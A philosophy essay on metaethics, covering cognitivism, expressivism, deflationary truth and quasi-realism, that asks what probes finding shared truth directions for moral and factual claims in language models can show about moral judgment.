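# Deflationary truth, quasi-realism, and what shared moral and factual representations in language models can show

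## What do cognitivists and noncognitivists disagree about, and what does a probe see?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are, rather than which ones people should accept. One long-running dispute is about what state of mind a sentence such as "Cruelty is wrong" expresses. Cognitivists hold that someone who sincerely says this expresses a belief, which can be true or false just as the belief that Paris is in France can. Noncognitivists hold that the speaker expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of cruelty or a plan to avoid it.

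Until recently, the evidence in the debate between cognitivists and noncognitivists came from how people talk, argue and act on what they say. Language models offer a new kind of evidence because researchers can measure what happens inside a model while it processes a moral sentence. Such measurements suggest that a model's verdicts on moral claims and its verdicts on plain facts partly share internal representations. Whether this supports cognitivism depends on what the two camps disagree about and on what the measuring device, called a probe, detects.

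### One sentence, several theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) explains that two questions sort most of the positions: whether claims like "Cruelty is wrong" purport to report facts, and whether any such claims are true. A moral realist answers yes to both. An error theorist answers yes to the first and no to the second. A noncognitivist answers no to the first, so the second doesn't arise.

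Realism is the position closest to the surface of ordinary speech. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, uses "cruelty is wrong" as an example. Realists hold that people who say this mean to report a moral fact, and that there are such facts. The stronger, more traditional form of realism adds that these facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond, which is carbon whatever people believe about it but is worth $1,000 only because people value it that much. A realist of the stronger kind thinks the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's being carbon. Someone who thinks it is like the diamond's price still holds that moral claims report facts and that some of them are true.

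Error theorists agree with realists that someone who makes a moral claim is trying to state a truth, but they think the attempt always fails. The usual comparison is with atheism. An atheist thinks "God loves you" is meant to state a truth but is not true, because God does not exist. Similarly, error theorists think "Cruelty is wrong" ascribes a property, wrongness, that nothing has. They conclude that it is false, along with every other sentence that ascribes a moral property to something.

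This view rests largely on two considerations. First, it is hard to say what wrongness is, over and above the cruelty, and how anyone could come to know about it. Second, the error theorist argues that, given their upbringing and feelings, people would think cruelty wrong even if there were no such thing as wrongness. By contrast, people believe that a table is made of wood partly because it is. If it had been steel, it would have looked and felt different, and they would have believed something else. Realists dispute both points, often by identifying moral properties with natural ones that do explain things.

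Error theorists are cognitivists, because they hold that moral judgments are beliefs, but they deny that there are any moral facts. Cognitivism therefore does not imply realism. Even a conclusive proof that moral judgments are beliefs would leave open whether any of them are true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes two claims in noncognitivism. The first is that moral sentences have no substantial truth conditions, meaning that they describe no state of the world that would make them true. The second is that the state of mind a moral sentence expresses is not a belief. A. J. Ayer held an extreme version of both in 1936. He thought saying "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to much the same as saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of horror. Noncognitivists today mostly hold weaker versions, and many allow that moral sentences are true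 or false in some undemanding sense.

Expressivism is the main modern form of the view. Expressivists hold that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes they express. A person can convey dislike of a play by saying "I dislike this play" or by booing. The sentence reports her attitude, and is false if she secretly enjoyed the play, whereas the boo expresses dislike without reporting it. Expressivists think "Cruelty is wrong" is closer to the boo, though much more articulate, and does not mean "I disapprove of cruelty". The expressivist Allan Gibbard first took the attitude to be acceptance of a system of norms, and later something like a plan. As van Roojen (2015) notes in *Expressivism*, most expressivists now are also quasi-realists. They try to vindicate everyday moral talk, including talk of moral truth, while starting from attitudes alone.

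Moral sentences behave grammatically like any others. "The cat is brown" can be the "if" part of a conditional or the premise of an argument. We can turn it into a question, say that Mary believes it, and call it true. All of this works for "Cruelty is wrong" too. Cognitivists can easily explain this by saying that both sentences state beliefs, but noncognitivists need a different explanation. The likeness also matters for language models, because they learn from how people use sentences.

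### Reading a model's activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each list has 8,192 numbers, so one can treat each token as a point in 8,192-dimensional space.

As a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose that each statement is a dot on a sheet of graph paper, with true factual statements ("Paris is in France") clustered around (2, 1) and false ones ("Paris is in Spain") around (−2, −1). The arrow from the centre of the false cluster to the centre of the true one, (4, 2), is a truth direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier built from this direction. It multiplies a dot's first coordinate by 4 and its second by 2, adds the results, and labels the statement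 true if the sum is above zero. The centre of the true cluster scores 10 and the centre of the false cluster scores −10. Other methods choose the weights differently, but every linear probe compares a weighted sum with a cut-off.

We can plot moral statements on the same sheet, with the acceptable ones ("Cruelty is wrong") around (1, 2) and the unacceptable ones ("Cruelty is fine") around (−1, −2). The factual probe gives these centres 8 and −8, so it sorts the moral statements correctly even though it was built without any. Researchers call this transfer, or generalization, from one domain to another. The moral and factual directions overlap only partly, though. The moral arrow runs along (2, 4), and the cosine of the angle between it and the factual arrow is 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

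A probe can fail to transfer even when the domains share a truth direction. Suppose a third kind of statement has its true cluster at (1, −2) and its false cluster at (−1, 2). The factual probe scores both centres 0 and does no better than chance. Yet the weights (3, −1) give the true clusters of all three domains positive scores (5, 1 and 5) and the false clusters the matching negative ones. Training on facts alone missed this shared direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument about real models in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They hold that models have both broad truth directions and narrow, domain-specific ones, so poor transfer does not rule out a shared direction, nor does good transfer rule out domain-specific ones.

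A probe can find a direction in a model's activations, but it can't show whether the model uses that direction. To test this, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it runs and watching the output. In the toy picture, adding (4, 2) to the centre of the false factual cluster gives the centre of the true one. Adding it to the centre of the unacceptable moral cluster gives (3, 0), which a probe built from the moral statements would count as acceptable. If the same change made a real model begin to endorse an unacceptable moral statement, that would be evidence that the direction helps produce its answers. If nothing changed, the probe may have found a by-product. Ying and colleagues could read very general truth directions off their model, but steering along them slightly worsened its answers, while narrower directions steered it better.

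The idea of a truth direction took its familiar form in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied models that newer ones have since replaced. Marks and Tegmark wrote short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, then plotted a model's activations for them along the two directions in which they varied most. True and false statements separated visibly. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others with a different topic and structure. When LLaMA-13B was shown true statements and asked to label them, it gave "TRUE" an average probability of 77%. After Marks and Tegmark shifted its activations along the truth direction, it gave "FALSE" an average probability of 92%.

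They also had to rule out that the direction just tracked how probable a text is. Negations help, because a model that has read "China is not a country in" rates "Asia" the most likely next word, which makes the statement false. Steering with directions built from merely likely and unlikely text also had less effect. They acknowledged that they could not distinguish truth from common belief, because with statements this uncontroversial, a probe for either would give the same readings.

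The same ambiguity affects the moral case. Ying and colleagues found that probes built from factual statements classify ethical ones well, and vice versa. Their ethical items are short descriptions of conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information", which count as positive when the behaviour is "generally recognized as ethical". A probe that tracked general acceptance in either domain would also pass this test.

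### The inference, and the reply to it

The argument from these findings to cognitivism runs as follows.

1. In a language model, verdicts on moral claims and verdicts on factual claims share a representation: they lie, at least in part, along the same directions.
2. The states that carry the factual verdicts are beliefs.
3. So the states that carry the moral verdicts are beliefs.
4. So cognitivism is right: moral judgments are beliefs.

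Premise 1 is an empirical claim with a fair amount of support, subject to the doubt about general acceptance. Premise 2 is more contested than it sounds. Some philosophers have argued that language models cannot have beliefs at all. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, by B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, rejects those arguments and treats the question as largely empirical. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies four tests that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed: the candidate belief states should track the truth, steering them should change what the model does, they should cohere, and they should work the same way across subjects. Large models did well on the first two tests and moderately on coherence, and they passed the last when the probes were trained on diverse data. That is probably enough for belief on undemanding accounts, and a noncognitivist can grant premise 2 without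 giving up much.

The weak point in the argument is the move to step 3, which relies on an unstated principle that if two states share a representation in this way, they are the same kind of state. A probe does little to support that principle. In the toy picture, it shows only that two sets of dots fall on the same sides of a line. Which side a dot falls on could depend on belief, readiness to assert the sentence, or the approval of most of the people who wrote the training text.

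Step 4 then jumps from models to people. A model might hold the ordinary belief that people condemn cruelty, and a noncognitivist about human moral judgment would have no reason to object.

A noncognitivist can expect the same overlap between moral and factual representations. On a deflationary theory of truth, calling "Cruelty is wrong" true is just saying again that cruelty is wrong, and anyone who holds the attitude this sentence expresses is entitled to say that. People therefore assert, deny and reason with moral sentences much as they do with factual ones, so we could expect a model that learns from their writing to represent the two alike, whatever state of mind the moral sentences express.

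The reply affects the two noncognitivist denials differently. Finding that a model handles moral sentences as true or false is awkward for Ayer, who denied that they are either, but much less so for his successors. Harold (2012) observes in *Cognitivism, Non-Cognitivism, and Skepticism about Folk Psychology* that defenders of a minimalist theory of truth hold that moral claims can be true or false, in the minimal sense, without expressing beliefs. The psychological denial is the one still in dispute, and the inference bears on it only if the unstated principle is granted.

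Whether a model's moral states are beliefs or attitudes could affect how it behaves. People are supposed to give up beliefs that they learn are false. Someone who becomes convinced that there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, stops believing that a candle gives it off. The error theorist argues similarly that nothing has the property of wrongness, so "Cruelty is wrong" is false. If a model's moral states are ordinary beliefs, and its refusal to help with something cruel depends on them, then a model that accepted this argument might lose both the belief and the refusal. If the states are attitudes, such as disapproval of cruelty, the absence of moral facts cannot show them to be mistaken, because they do not purport to report such facts.

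The danger is conditional, and philosophers' behaviour suggests that it is easy to exaggerate. Error theorists are not known for being cruel, and some, including J. L. Mackie, propose keeping a reformed moral vocabulary because it helps to guide conduct and coordinate people. Attitudes are also vulnerable to some arguments, since a person can come to see that her disapproval rests on a factual mistake. Still, the two cases call for different precautions, and if the noncognitivist's reply is sound, a developer cannot tell from a shared truth direction which case a given model presents.

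## What does calling a moral claim true add, on a deflationary theory?

The noncognitivist's reply relies on deflationism, a family of theories on which truth has no deeper nature. If some version of deflationism is right, anyone who understands the word "true" may have to treat moral and factual claims alike in some ways.

### What the word "true" is for

Deflationists build their theories around a pattern that philosophers call the equivalence schema:

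"p" is true if and only if p.

Each instance of the schema has the same declarative sentence in both places. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and "Cruelty is wrong" is true if and only if cruelty is wrong. Hardly anyone disputes instances like the one about snow, leaving aside paradoxical cases such as "This sentence is not true". Deflationists differ from other philosophers in thinking there is nothing more to truth than these instances.

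Correspondence theorists think that calling a claim true adds more than deflationists allow. On a simple version of their theory, "The cat is brown" is true because "the cat" picks out a particular animal, "brown" picks out a colour, and the animal has that colour. "Cruelty is wrong" would then be true only if "wrong" picked out a property and cruelty had it. Realists can accept this, but expressivists who accept it have to give up moral truth, because they don't think the function of "wrong" is to pick out a property.

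Deflationists doubt that true statements have any such underlying feature in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) compares "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" with "The earth revolves around the sun". Venezuela's political history explains the first truth, the physical nature of the solar system explains the second, and no further explanation covers both. Mammals, by contrast, share an ancestry that explains why each of them is a mammal. If "Cruelty is wrong" is true, a deflationist can say that whatever makes cruelty wrong, perhaps the suffering it causes, explains its truth, and that identifying this explanation is a task for ethics rather than for a theory of truth.

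Frank Ramsey proposed an early version of deflationism, the redundancy theory, in 1927. He held that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered". Ayer took the same view of the word "true", but he also thought that moral sentences are neither true nor false. These views are hard to combine. If "It is true that stealing is wrong" means only what "Stealing is wrong" means, someone who is willing to say that stealing is wrong should be willing to call that claim true. Ayer avoided this conflict by denying that "Stealing is wrong" states anything that could be true.

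Ramsey saw that "He is always right" is harder to deal with than the sentence about Caesar, because deleting the reference to truth would leave no statement behind. He suggested reading it as "For all p, if he asserts p, then p". Ordinary English has no good way to say this, because words like "everything" and "it" stand in for things, but the last "p" has to stand in for a whole sentence.

Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, defends minimalism, the best-known modern version of deflationism. He thinks we have the word "true" precisely because it lets us endorse a claim without stating it. Suppose I trust Oscar's judgement about food, but I didn't catch what he just said. Without the word "true", I would have to express my trust with an endless list: if Oscar said that eels are good, then eels are good; if he said that milk is white, then milk is white; and so on. With it, I can just say "What Oscar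 said is true." When I find out that he said eels are good, I can conclude that eels are good.

Horwich thinks the redundancy theory cannot explain this inference. "What Oscar said is true" appears to ascribe something to Oscar's remark, as "What Oscar said is surprising" does, and the inference depends on that form. So he accepts that truth is a property, but one without any hidden structure, unlike magnetism, whose nature physicists could discover. He also denies that "It is true that eels are good" has exactly the same meaning as "Eels are good". We are disposed to infer either from the other, and on his view that disposition gives "true" its meaning and explains everything else we do with the word.

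Two critics have argued that minimalism is unstable. Paul Boghossian claimed that minimalists must say both that truth is a property and that it is not. Horwich replies that truth is a property in the undemanding sense in which any predicate stands for one, and that minimalists deny only that it has an underlying nature. Crispin Wright argued that truth must be a real property because we want our statements to be true, and because truth differs from justification, since a well-supported statement can still be false.

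Horwich thinks he can explain why people want true beliefs without giving truth a nature. Someone who wants to escape, and believes that she will escape if she runs, will run, and she will get what she wants if running does lead to escape. So she wants to have this belief only if she will in fact escape by running. We use the word "true" to generalize this to all such beliefs. I find this convincing for beliefs about the results of actions, but it is less obvious how it would work for "Cruelty is wrong", which does not predict the result of an action. Horwich could say that any belief may serve as a premise from which we infer a belief that guides action, but an expressivist would still need to explain why people care about getting moral questions right.

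### Four schemas

Expressivists who are attracted to minimalism rarely stop at truth. In metaethics, the usual package has four schemas.

- Truth: "p" is true if and only if p.
- Belief: "p" expresses a belief if and only if "p" is truth-apt, meaning that it is able to be true or false.
- Property: a thing has the property of being F if and only if "It is F" is true of that thing.
- Representation: "p" represents a thing as F if and only if "p" has the truth condition that the thing is F.

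Suppose someone disapproves of cruelty and sincerely says "Cruelty is wrong". The truth schema lets her add that "Cruelty is wrong" is true, and the property schema lets her add that cruelty has the property of being wrong. The sentence's truth condition is that cruelty is wrong, so by the representation schema it represents cruelty as wrong. If the sentence is truth-apt, the belief schema implies that it expresses a belief. She can therefore say everything that seemed to make someone a moral realist, although she started with only disapproval.

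She couldn't have done this with "Down with cruelty!", because putting it into the truth schema gives "'Down with cruelty!' is true if and only if down with cruelty!", which isn't grammatical. She could start with "Cruelty is wrong" because it is a declarative sentence.

Realists can accept the four schemas too, but they reject the minimalist's further claim that the schemas are all there is to the notions. A realist might think that "wrong" represents wrongness because of some relation between the word and the property, perhaps a causal one, like the relation between "cat" and cats. Minimalists deny that there is any such relation, and many doubt that it makes sense to ask for one. This denial lets expressivists use the realist's vocabulary without accepting the realist's view of the world. It also makes it hard to say what still separates expressivism from realism, a difficulty philosophers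 call the problem of creeping minimalism.

Minimalists about truth face some pressure to be minimalists about related notions too. *Quasirealism as Semantic Dispensability* gives a short argument for extending minimalism to belief. To believe something is to regard it as true, and calling a claim true is just another way of making the claim. So to have a belief is just to be in a state that one could express with a declarative sentence. Moretti, in *On creeping minimalism and the nature of minimal entities*, thinks the pressure is general, because ordinary notions such as truth, fact and property are so closely connected that anyone who uses the minimal version of one ends up using the minimal versions of many others.

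The case for exhaustiveness is nevertheless much stronger for truth than for belief. We use the notion of truth to generalize over claims, and Horwich can point out that the truth schema is all we need for that. But we use the notion of belief to help explain behavior. When a dog waits under a tree because it thinks there is a squirrel up there, a schema about which sentences express beliefs does little to tell us what state the dog is in. A minimalist could say that it is a state we could express by saying "There is a squirrel up the tree", but that leaves out what explains the waiting.

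### Does truth-aptness come free?

One step in the walk through the schemas depended on the assumption that "Cruelty is wrong" is truth-apt. In 1994, philosophers disagreed sharply about whether minimalism about truth guarantees this.

According to Moretti, minimalists typically use a superficial test of truth-aptness, or whether a sentence can be true or false. A sentence passes if it is declarative and speakers share acknowledged standards for using it properly. "Cruelty is wrong" easily passes because it is declarative, and we would think that someone who called every act of kindness wrong and every act of torture fine had misunderstood the word "wrong".

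If this is the right test, then noncognitivism of Ayer's kind is false. Boghossian had made a related point in 1990, arguing that anyone who says a class of sentences has no truth conditions needs a more robust notion of truth than the deflationist's. Wright also favoured an undemanding test and thought it counted against expressivism. He concluded that realists and their opponents should stop arguing about whether moral sentences can be true and look for some other difference between moral talk and, say, physics.

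Michael Smith argued in *Why Expressivists About Value Should Love Minimalism About Truth* (1994) that minimalism leaves expressivists better off. On his view, a theory of what truth is doesn't settle which sentences are truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false. An expressivist could therefore be a minimalist about truth and still deny that moral sentences are truth-apt, on the ground that they do not express beliefs. John Divers and Alexander Miller replied in the same issue of *Analysis* with *Why Expressivists About Value Should Not Love Minimalism About Truth* (1994). They objected that the considerations that support a minimal account of truth also support a minimal account of truth-aptness, which moral sentences satisfy even if expressivists deny it. Smith defended his position in *Minimalism, Truth-Aptitude, and Belief* (1994).

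He then developed it with Frank Jackson and Graham Oppy in *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994). They took no position on whether truth is minimal, but argued that truth-aptness is not. Their argument relies on a premise that everybody is supposed to accept, that a truth-apt sentence can give the content of a belief. A belief is a state with a particular psychological role, which includes responding to evidence and combining with desires to produce action. So to find out whether "Cruelty is wrong" is truth-apt, we have to find out whether the state it expresses plays that role, and we can't learn that from the sentence's grammar.

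The two sides use the schema linking truth-aptness and belief in opposite directions. A minimalist starts from the fact that "Cruelty is wrong" is truth-apt and concludes that it expresses a belief. Jackson, Oppy and Smith think we must establish that it expresses a belief before we can conclude that it is truth-apt. Who is right depends on whether belief is as thin a notion as truth. We rely on beliefs to explain what people and dogs do, so I think Jackson, Oppy and Smith have the stronger argument about belief. It is less clear that they are right about truth-aptness, because one could instead give up the connection between truth-aptness and belief, as the minimalists Harold describes do when they allow moral truth without moral belief.

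Horwich suggests roughly this compromise, except that he also accepts talk of moral beliefs. He thinks minimalism is compatible with the central insight of the emotivists (the early noncognitivists, such as Ayer), but that they expressed it badly. They should grant that there are moral propositions, which people assert and believe and which satisfy the truth schema, and say that moral claims are distinctive in how they get their meaning. On this view, very roughly, "X is good" means what it does because people assert it when and only when they want X, though it does not report that they want X. Horwich claims only that minimalism doesn't rule this view out, not that it is right.

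Some speakers don't seem to use "true" as Horwich describes. The philosopher Mark Richard pointed out that some people affirm "Killing is wrong" but refuse to call it true, because they think moral claims don't state facts. Horwich grants that such people may have a restricted concept of truth, on which the schema holds only for sentences with factual content. He thinks the rest of us have the unrestricted concept, because we need to generalize about claims of every kind. If Nadia said that Paris is in France and that killing is wrong, someone with the restricted concept could agree with both remarks but would still have to deny that everything Nadia said is true.

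### From the word to the mind

Nadia's remarks also show why deflationism might lead us to expect some common treatment of moral and factual claims. Suppose a speaker trusts Nadia completely and accepts that everything Nadia said at dinner is true, without yet knowing what she said. Once the speaker learns what the remarks were, she can reason as follows.

1. Everything Nadia said is true.
2. Nadia said that cruelty is wrong.
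3. So it is true that cruelty is wrong.
4. So cruelty is wrong.

She can reason in the same way to the conclusion that Paris is in France. When she accepted the first line, she didn't know whether Nadia had been talking about ethics or geography, so in trusting Nadia she had to be ready to accept either kind of claim.

Someone who is competent with the unrestricted word "true" accepts "Cruelty is wrong" if and only if she accepts that it is true, and she treats "Paris is in France" in the same way. The word means the same in both cases, so her moral and factual commitments share the status of being claims she would call true. It is natural to think of this as one state, acceptance, that she can have towards any declarative sentence. On the emotivist view that Horwich describes, she would accept a claim about what is good because of her wants, and would typically accept a claim about Paris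 because of evidence, but the acceptance would still have something in common.

Deflationism would change how we interpret a truth direction that works for both moral and factual claims. If correspondence theorists are right, representing a claim as true means representing it as matching the facts. A system that represented moral and factual claims as true in the same way would then seem to treat moral claims as attempts to describe facts, as cognitivists say they are. On a deflationary theory, the same finding may mean only that the system accepts both kinds of claim, and expressivists have never denied that moral claims can be accepted.

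However, deflationism alone doesn't predict that anyone will find such a direction, because it is a theory of truth and of our concept of truth. Horwich does say that speakers are disposed to accept instances of the schema, but he identifies this disposition by what they accept and leaves open what happens inside them when they do.

One speaker might keep a single mental list of all the claims she accepts, while another keeps one list for moral claims and one for factual claims. To decide whether a claim is true, the second speaker works out what kind of claim it is and checks the matching list. Both call "Cruelty is wrong" true exactly when they accept it, and both can draw the right conclusions about Nadia, so we could not tell them apart by how they use the word "true". But a probe trained on factual claims to detect whether a claim is on a speaker's list would also work for moral claims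 in the first speaker, and might be useless for them in the second.

To get from deflationism to overlap, then, we need to add the premise that the system implements acceptance in the same way for moral and factual claims. This is plausible, since it seems wasteful to keep two lists of accepted claims that work in the same way, and a single list makes it easier to reason from moral and factual premises together. One way of accepting claims might also be easier to learn from text than two. But these considerations are about reasoning and learning, not truth. If researchers had found no overlap at all, a deflationist could have concluded that models keep two lists, without changing her theory of truth.

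Cognitivists need a similar premise. Even if moral judgments are beliefs, a system need not store them along the same directions as its beliefs about geography. If one of the narrow directions that Ying and colleagues found worked for only one kind of factual statement, nobody would conclude that the model's verdicts on those statements were attitudes such as disapproval.

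## How does quasi-realism explain moral talk that behaves like factual talk?

On a deflationary theory, anyone who accepts a moral claim may call it true. The theory doesn't explain what state of mind accepting the claim involves, or how that state combines with others in reasoning. Expressivists have to explain both starting from attitudes, and quasi-realism is their attempt to do so. Simon Blackburn founded the programme, and Allan Gibbard developed another version. Some of the resulting theories give a better reason than deflationism does to expect moral and factual claims to share representations, because they apply the same logical operations to both.

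### Starting from disapproval

Berker (2020) describes the task in *Quasi-Dependence*. Quasi-realists begin with a simple sentence, "Kicking dogs is wrong", and say that a sincere speaker of it expresses a desire-like state, which we can call disapproval of kicking dogs. They then have to extend this account to "It's true that kicking dogs is wrong", "I think kicking trees is wrong, but I might be mistaken" and "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it". People with no interest in philosophy say such things, which sound like remarks about moral facts.

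Blackburn told the journal ethic@ in 2002 that quasi-realism matters to him most as an explanation. He wants to show how creatures with attitudes came to discuss moral propositions, and why nothing is wrong with their doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* reports that he distinguishes a fast track and a slow track. On the fast track, an expressivist earns the right to the word "true" and takes the rest to follow, much as the four minimalist schemas suggested. On the slow track, she explains what a speaker who has only attitudes could be doing with each construction in turn.

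Quasi-realists can easily explain "It's true that kicking dogs is wrong". By the equivalence schema, it expresses the same disapproval as "Kicking dogs is wrong". "Mary believes that kicking dogs is wrong" is not much harder to explain. It describes Mary as disapproving of kicking dogs, and the speaker need not share her disapproval.

"I might be mistaken" is harder to explain, because disapproval does not seem to be something that can be wrong. Blackburn answers that attitudes can improve. A person can become better informed, more imaginative or more impartial, and she can approve of these changes. When she says she might be mistaken about kicking trees, she allows that she might no longer disapprove of it after such changes.

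In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan grants that this explains many of our worries about moral error, but he thinks it fails for our deepest commitments. Suppose Ada disapproves of lying to the dying, and nothing she would count as an improvement would change her mind. Then on this account she cannot think that she might be wrong. Bert's approval of such lies is just as stable, and Ada thinks he is wrong. She therefore has to say that Bert's stable commitments can be mistaken but hers cannot.

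Blackburn, in *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, denied that quasi-realists have to accept this asymmetry. Ada need not treat whatever is stable in her outlook as guaranteed to be true. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) replies instead that smugness is a vice, and that the worry becomes manageable once we consider what is bad about smugness and what the corresponding virtue requires. An expressivist can admire that virtue as much as anyone. These replies help with the charge that Ada must be smug, but they do less to explain what state she expresses by saying "Even the commitments I would never give up might be wrong". Philosophers were still publishing proposals about this in 2020.

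### Wrong even if we all approved

Even if moral sentences express our attitudes, it doesn't follow that cruelty would stop being wrong if our attitudes changed. In *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, Sinclair (2008) points out that if he became enthusiastic about torture, he would say that torture is right. But his judgment would be misguided because torture would still cause the same pain.

Blackburn also explains what people are doing when they say that kicking dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it. He treats a person's moral sensibility as a device that takes in beliefs and produces attitudes. One sensibility produces disapproval from the belief that a dog is in pain, while another produces approval from the belief that everyone around here enjoys kicking dogs. The speaker endorses the first and rejects the second. When she imagines a world where everyone enjoys kicking dogs,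 she judges it by the attitudes she actually has, and she disapproves because the dogs there suffer as much as real ones.

The claim that cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it is therefore a moral claim, like "Cruelty is wrong". It expresses a view about which attitudes to hold and what to base them on. Blackburn wrote that "talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing", and he thinks the view that our approval would make cruelty all right is repugnant.

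Asking speakers about mind-independence won't show which of them are expressivists, because a realist and a quasi-realist will both say that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought. If the interviewer adds "really wrong, independently of us?", both will sincerely say yes again. The same answers from a language model would be no more informative. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists, whom critics often accuse of relativism, can answer the charge by copying the quasi-realist, and suggests that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant.

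Nick Zangwill objected that anyone who has moral concepts must accept mind-independence, the idea that applying a moral concept doesn't make the application correct. By contrast, people can reject a moral opinion and go on moralizing. Sinclair replies with the case of Freddy, who uses the word "blad" to express disapproval and thinks that calling something blad makes it blad. When someone asks why kicking dogs is blad, Freddy can answer that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it. Neither answer gives anyone else a reason to disapprove. Sinclair holds that the point of moral talk is to coordinate people's attitudes and actions, and that "blad" is not a moral word because it is useless for this. A claim of mind-independence can then both express an attitude and be something that anyone engaged in moral talk has to accept.

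Berker questions an earlier step, where Blackburn treats "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". Such conditionals can hold in both directions, but "because" holds in only one. Suppose that acts are required exactly when they maximize happiness. Then an act that wasn't required wouldn't maximize happiness, and an act that didn't maximize happiness wouldn't be required. But an act is required because it maximizes happiness, not the other way around. Berker suggests that expressivists start instead from the sense of "because" in which someone dislikes a man because he lies, though Berker also raises a problem for this proposal. His objection shows that quasi-realists need an account of moral explanation. It does not affect the claim about what would be wrong if we all approved, which does not contain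 "because".

Sharon Street argues that her evolutionary objection to moral realism applies to anyone who says moral truth is mind-independent, including quasi-realists who manage to justify calling it so. Evolution shaped our moral feelings. If moral truth is independent of those feelings, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had pushed our feelings towards the truth, so we should doubt that we know any moral truths.

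Blackburn replies that he has defended only the kind of independence in the example of the dogs. On his view, there is no further realm of moral truth for our feelings to miss. We use the moral sense we have to judge whether evolution led us well, and he thinks it did in leading us to value happiness over misery and to feel sympathy. Street anticipates this reply and contrasts moral judgment with perception. Creatures that can't detect rocks bump into them, so the explanation of our ability to see rocks mentions rocks. The explanation of why we value survival needs only the fact that creatures who value it tend to survive, whether or not survival is valuable. Blackburn thinks her standard would rule out every moral theory on which people can be mistaken, including her own. Street does seem to be right about the contrast, but expressivists can accept it because they never supposed that wrongness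 explains why we judge things wrong.

### "If" and "not"

So far the attitudes have belonged to whole sentences. In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle asked what happens when a moral sentence is only part of a longer one. Geach's example was an argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

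The argument is obviously valid. Someone can accept the conditional without objecting to lying, so the words "lying is wrong" express no disapproval there. If their meaning consisted in expressing disapproval, they would mean one thing in the first line and another in the conditional, and the argument would be invalid. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem.

Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, credits R. M. Hare with the standard reply. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" have different truth conditions, but nobody concludes that "green" changes its meaning between them. We need a rule that derives the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts. Expressivists therefore need a rule that derives the state expressed by the whole from the states expressed by its parts, and that explains why it is inconsistent to accept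 Geach's premises and reject his conclusion.

Blackburn proposes that someone who accepts a conditional ties herself to a tree, a branching set of commitments. As Sinclair develops the idea, a person who accepts Geach's conditional commits herself to disapproving of getting little brothers to lie if she comes to disapprove of lying. She also commits herself to giving up her disapproval of lying if she rejects disapproval of getting little brothers to lie. These commitments can involve beliefs too, so the account also applies to "If it rains, it pours." Schroeder objects that some accounts of this sort explain why it is inconsistent to accept the premises and reject the conclusion, but leave it doubtful whether accepting the premises commits anyone to accepting the conclusion.

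"Not" causes trouble even without an "if". Nicholas Unwin noticed that "Jon thinks that lying is wrong" has three places for it:

- Jon does not think that lying is wrong. (He may have no opinion.)
- Jon thinks that lying is not wrong. (He thinks it is permissible.)
- Jon thinks that not lying is wrong. (He thinks that people must lie.)

On the expressivist's account, Jon's original thought is disapproval of lying. The sentence "Jon disapproves of lying" has only two places for a "not". We can say that Jon doesn't disapprove of lying, or that he disapproves of not lying, but neither amounts to thinking that lying is permissible.

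Schroeder shows that this thought can't be disapproval of something else, if attitudes conflict as beliefs and intentions do, by having incompatible contents. Whistling, for example, is optional, so "Whistling is not wrong" and "Not whistling is not wrong" are both true. To conflict with "Whistling is wrong", the first would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with whistling. Likewise, the second would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with not whistling. But anything that rules out whistling is incompatible with anything that rules out not whistling, so the two sentences would contradict each other.

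Most expressivists have therefore added a second attitude, tolerance, and said that tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it, which is what they needed to explain. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons apply this strategy consistently, assigning a new kind of state to each new logical combination. Schroeder objects that this requires infinitely many kinds of attitude, with no explanation of why any of them conflict.

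### Worlds and plans

Gibbard describes states of mind in terms of what they rule out. Someone who believes that Tom lied has ruled out every possible world, or way the world could be, in which he didn't. Gibbard adds complete plans, which settle what to do in every situation a person could face. A world together with a plan gives the opinions of what he calls a hyperplanner, an imaginary person who has made up her mind about everything. We can represent what a sentence expresses by the set of hyperplanners who would accept it.

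A small example has two worlds and two plans. Tom lied about a broken vase in one world and told the truth about it in the other. One plan rules out lying and the other permits it. Tom did nothing else that either plan rules out. This table shows which of the four world-plan pairs each sentence leaves open.

| World and plan | "Tom lied" | "Lying is wrong" | "Tom did something wrong" | "If Tom lied, he did something wrong" |
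|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom lied; plan rules out lying | left | left | left | left |
| Tom lied; plan permits lying | left | struck out | struck out | struck out |
| Tom told the truth; plan rules out lying | struck out | left | struck out | left |
| Tom told the truth; plan permits lying | struck out | struck out | struck out | left |

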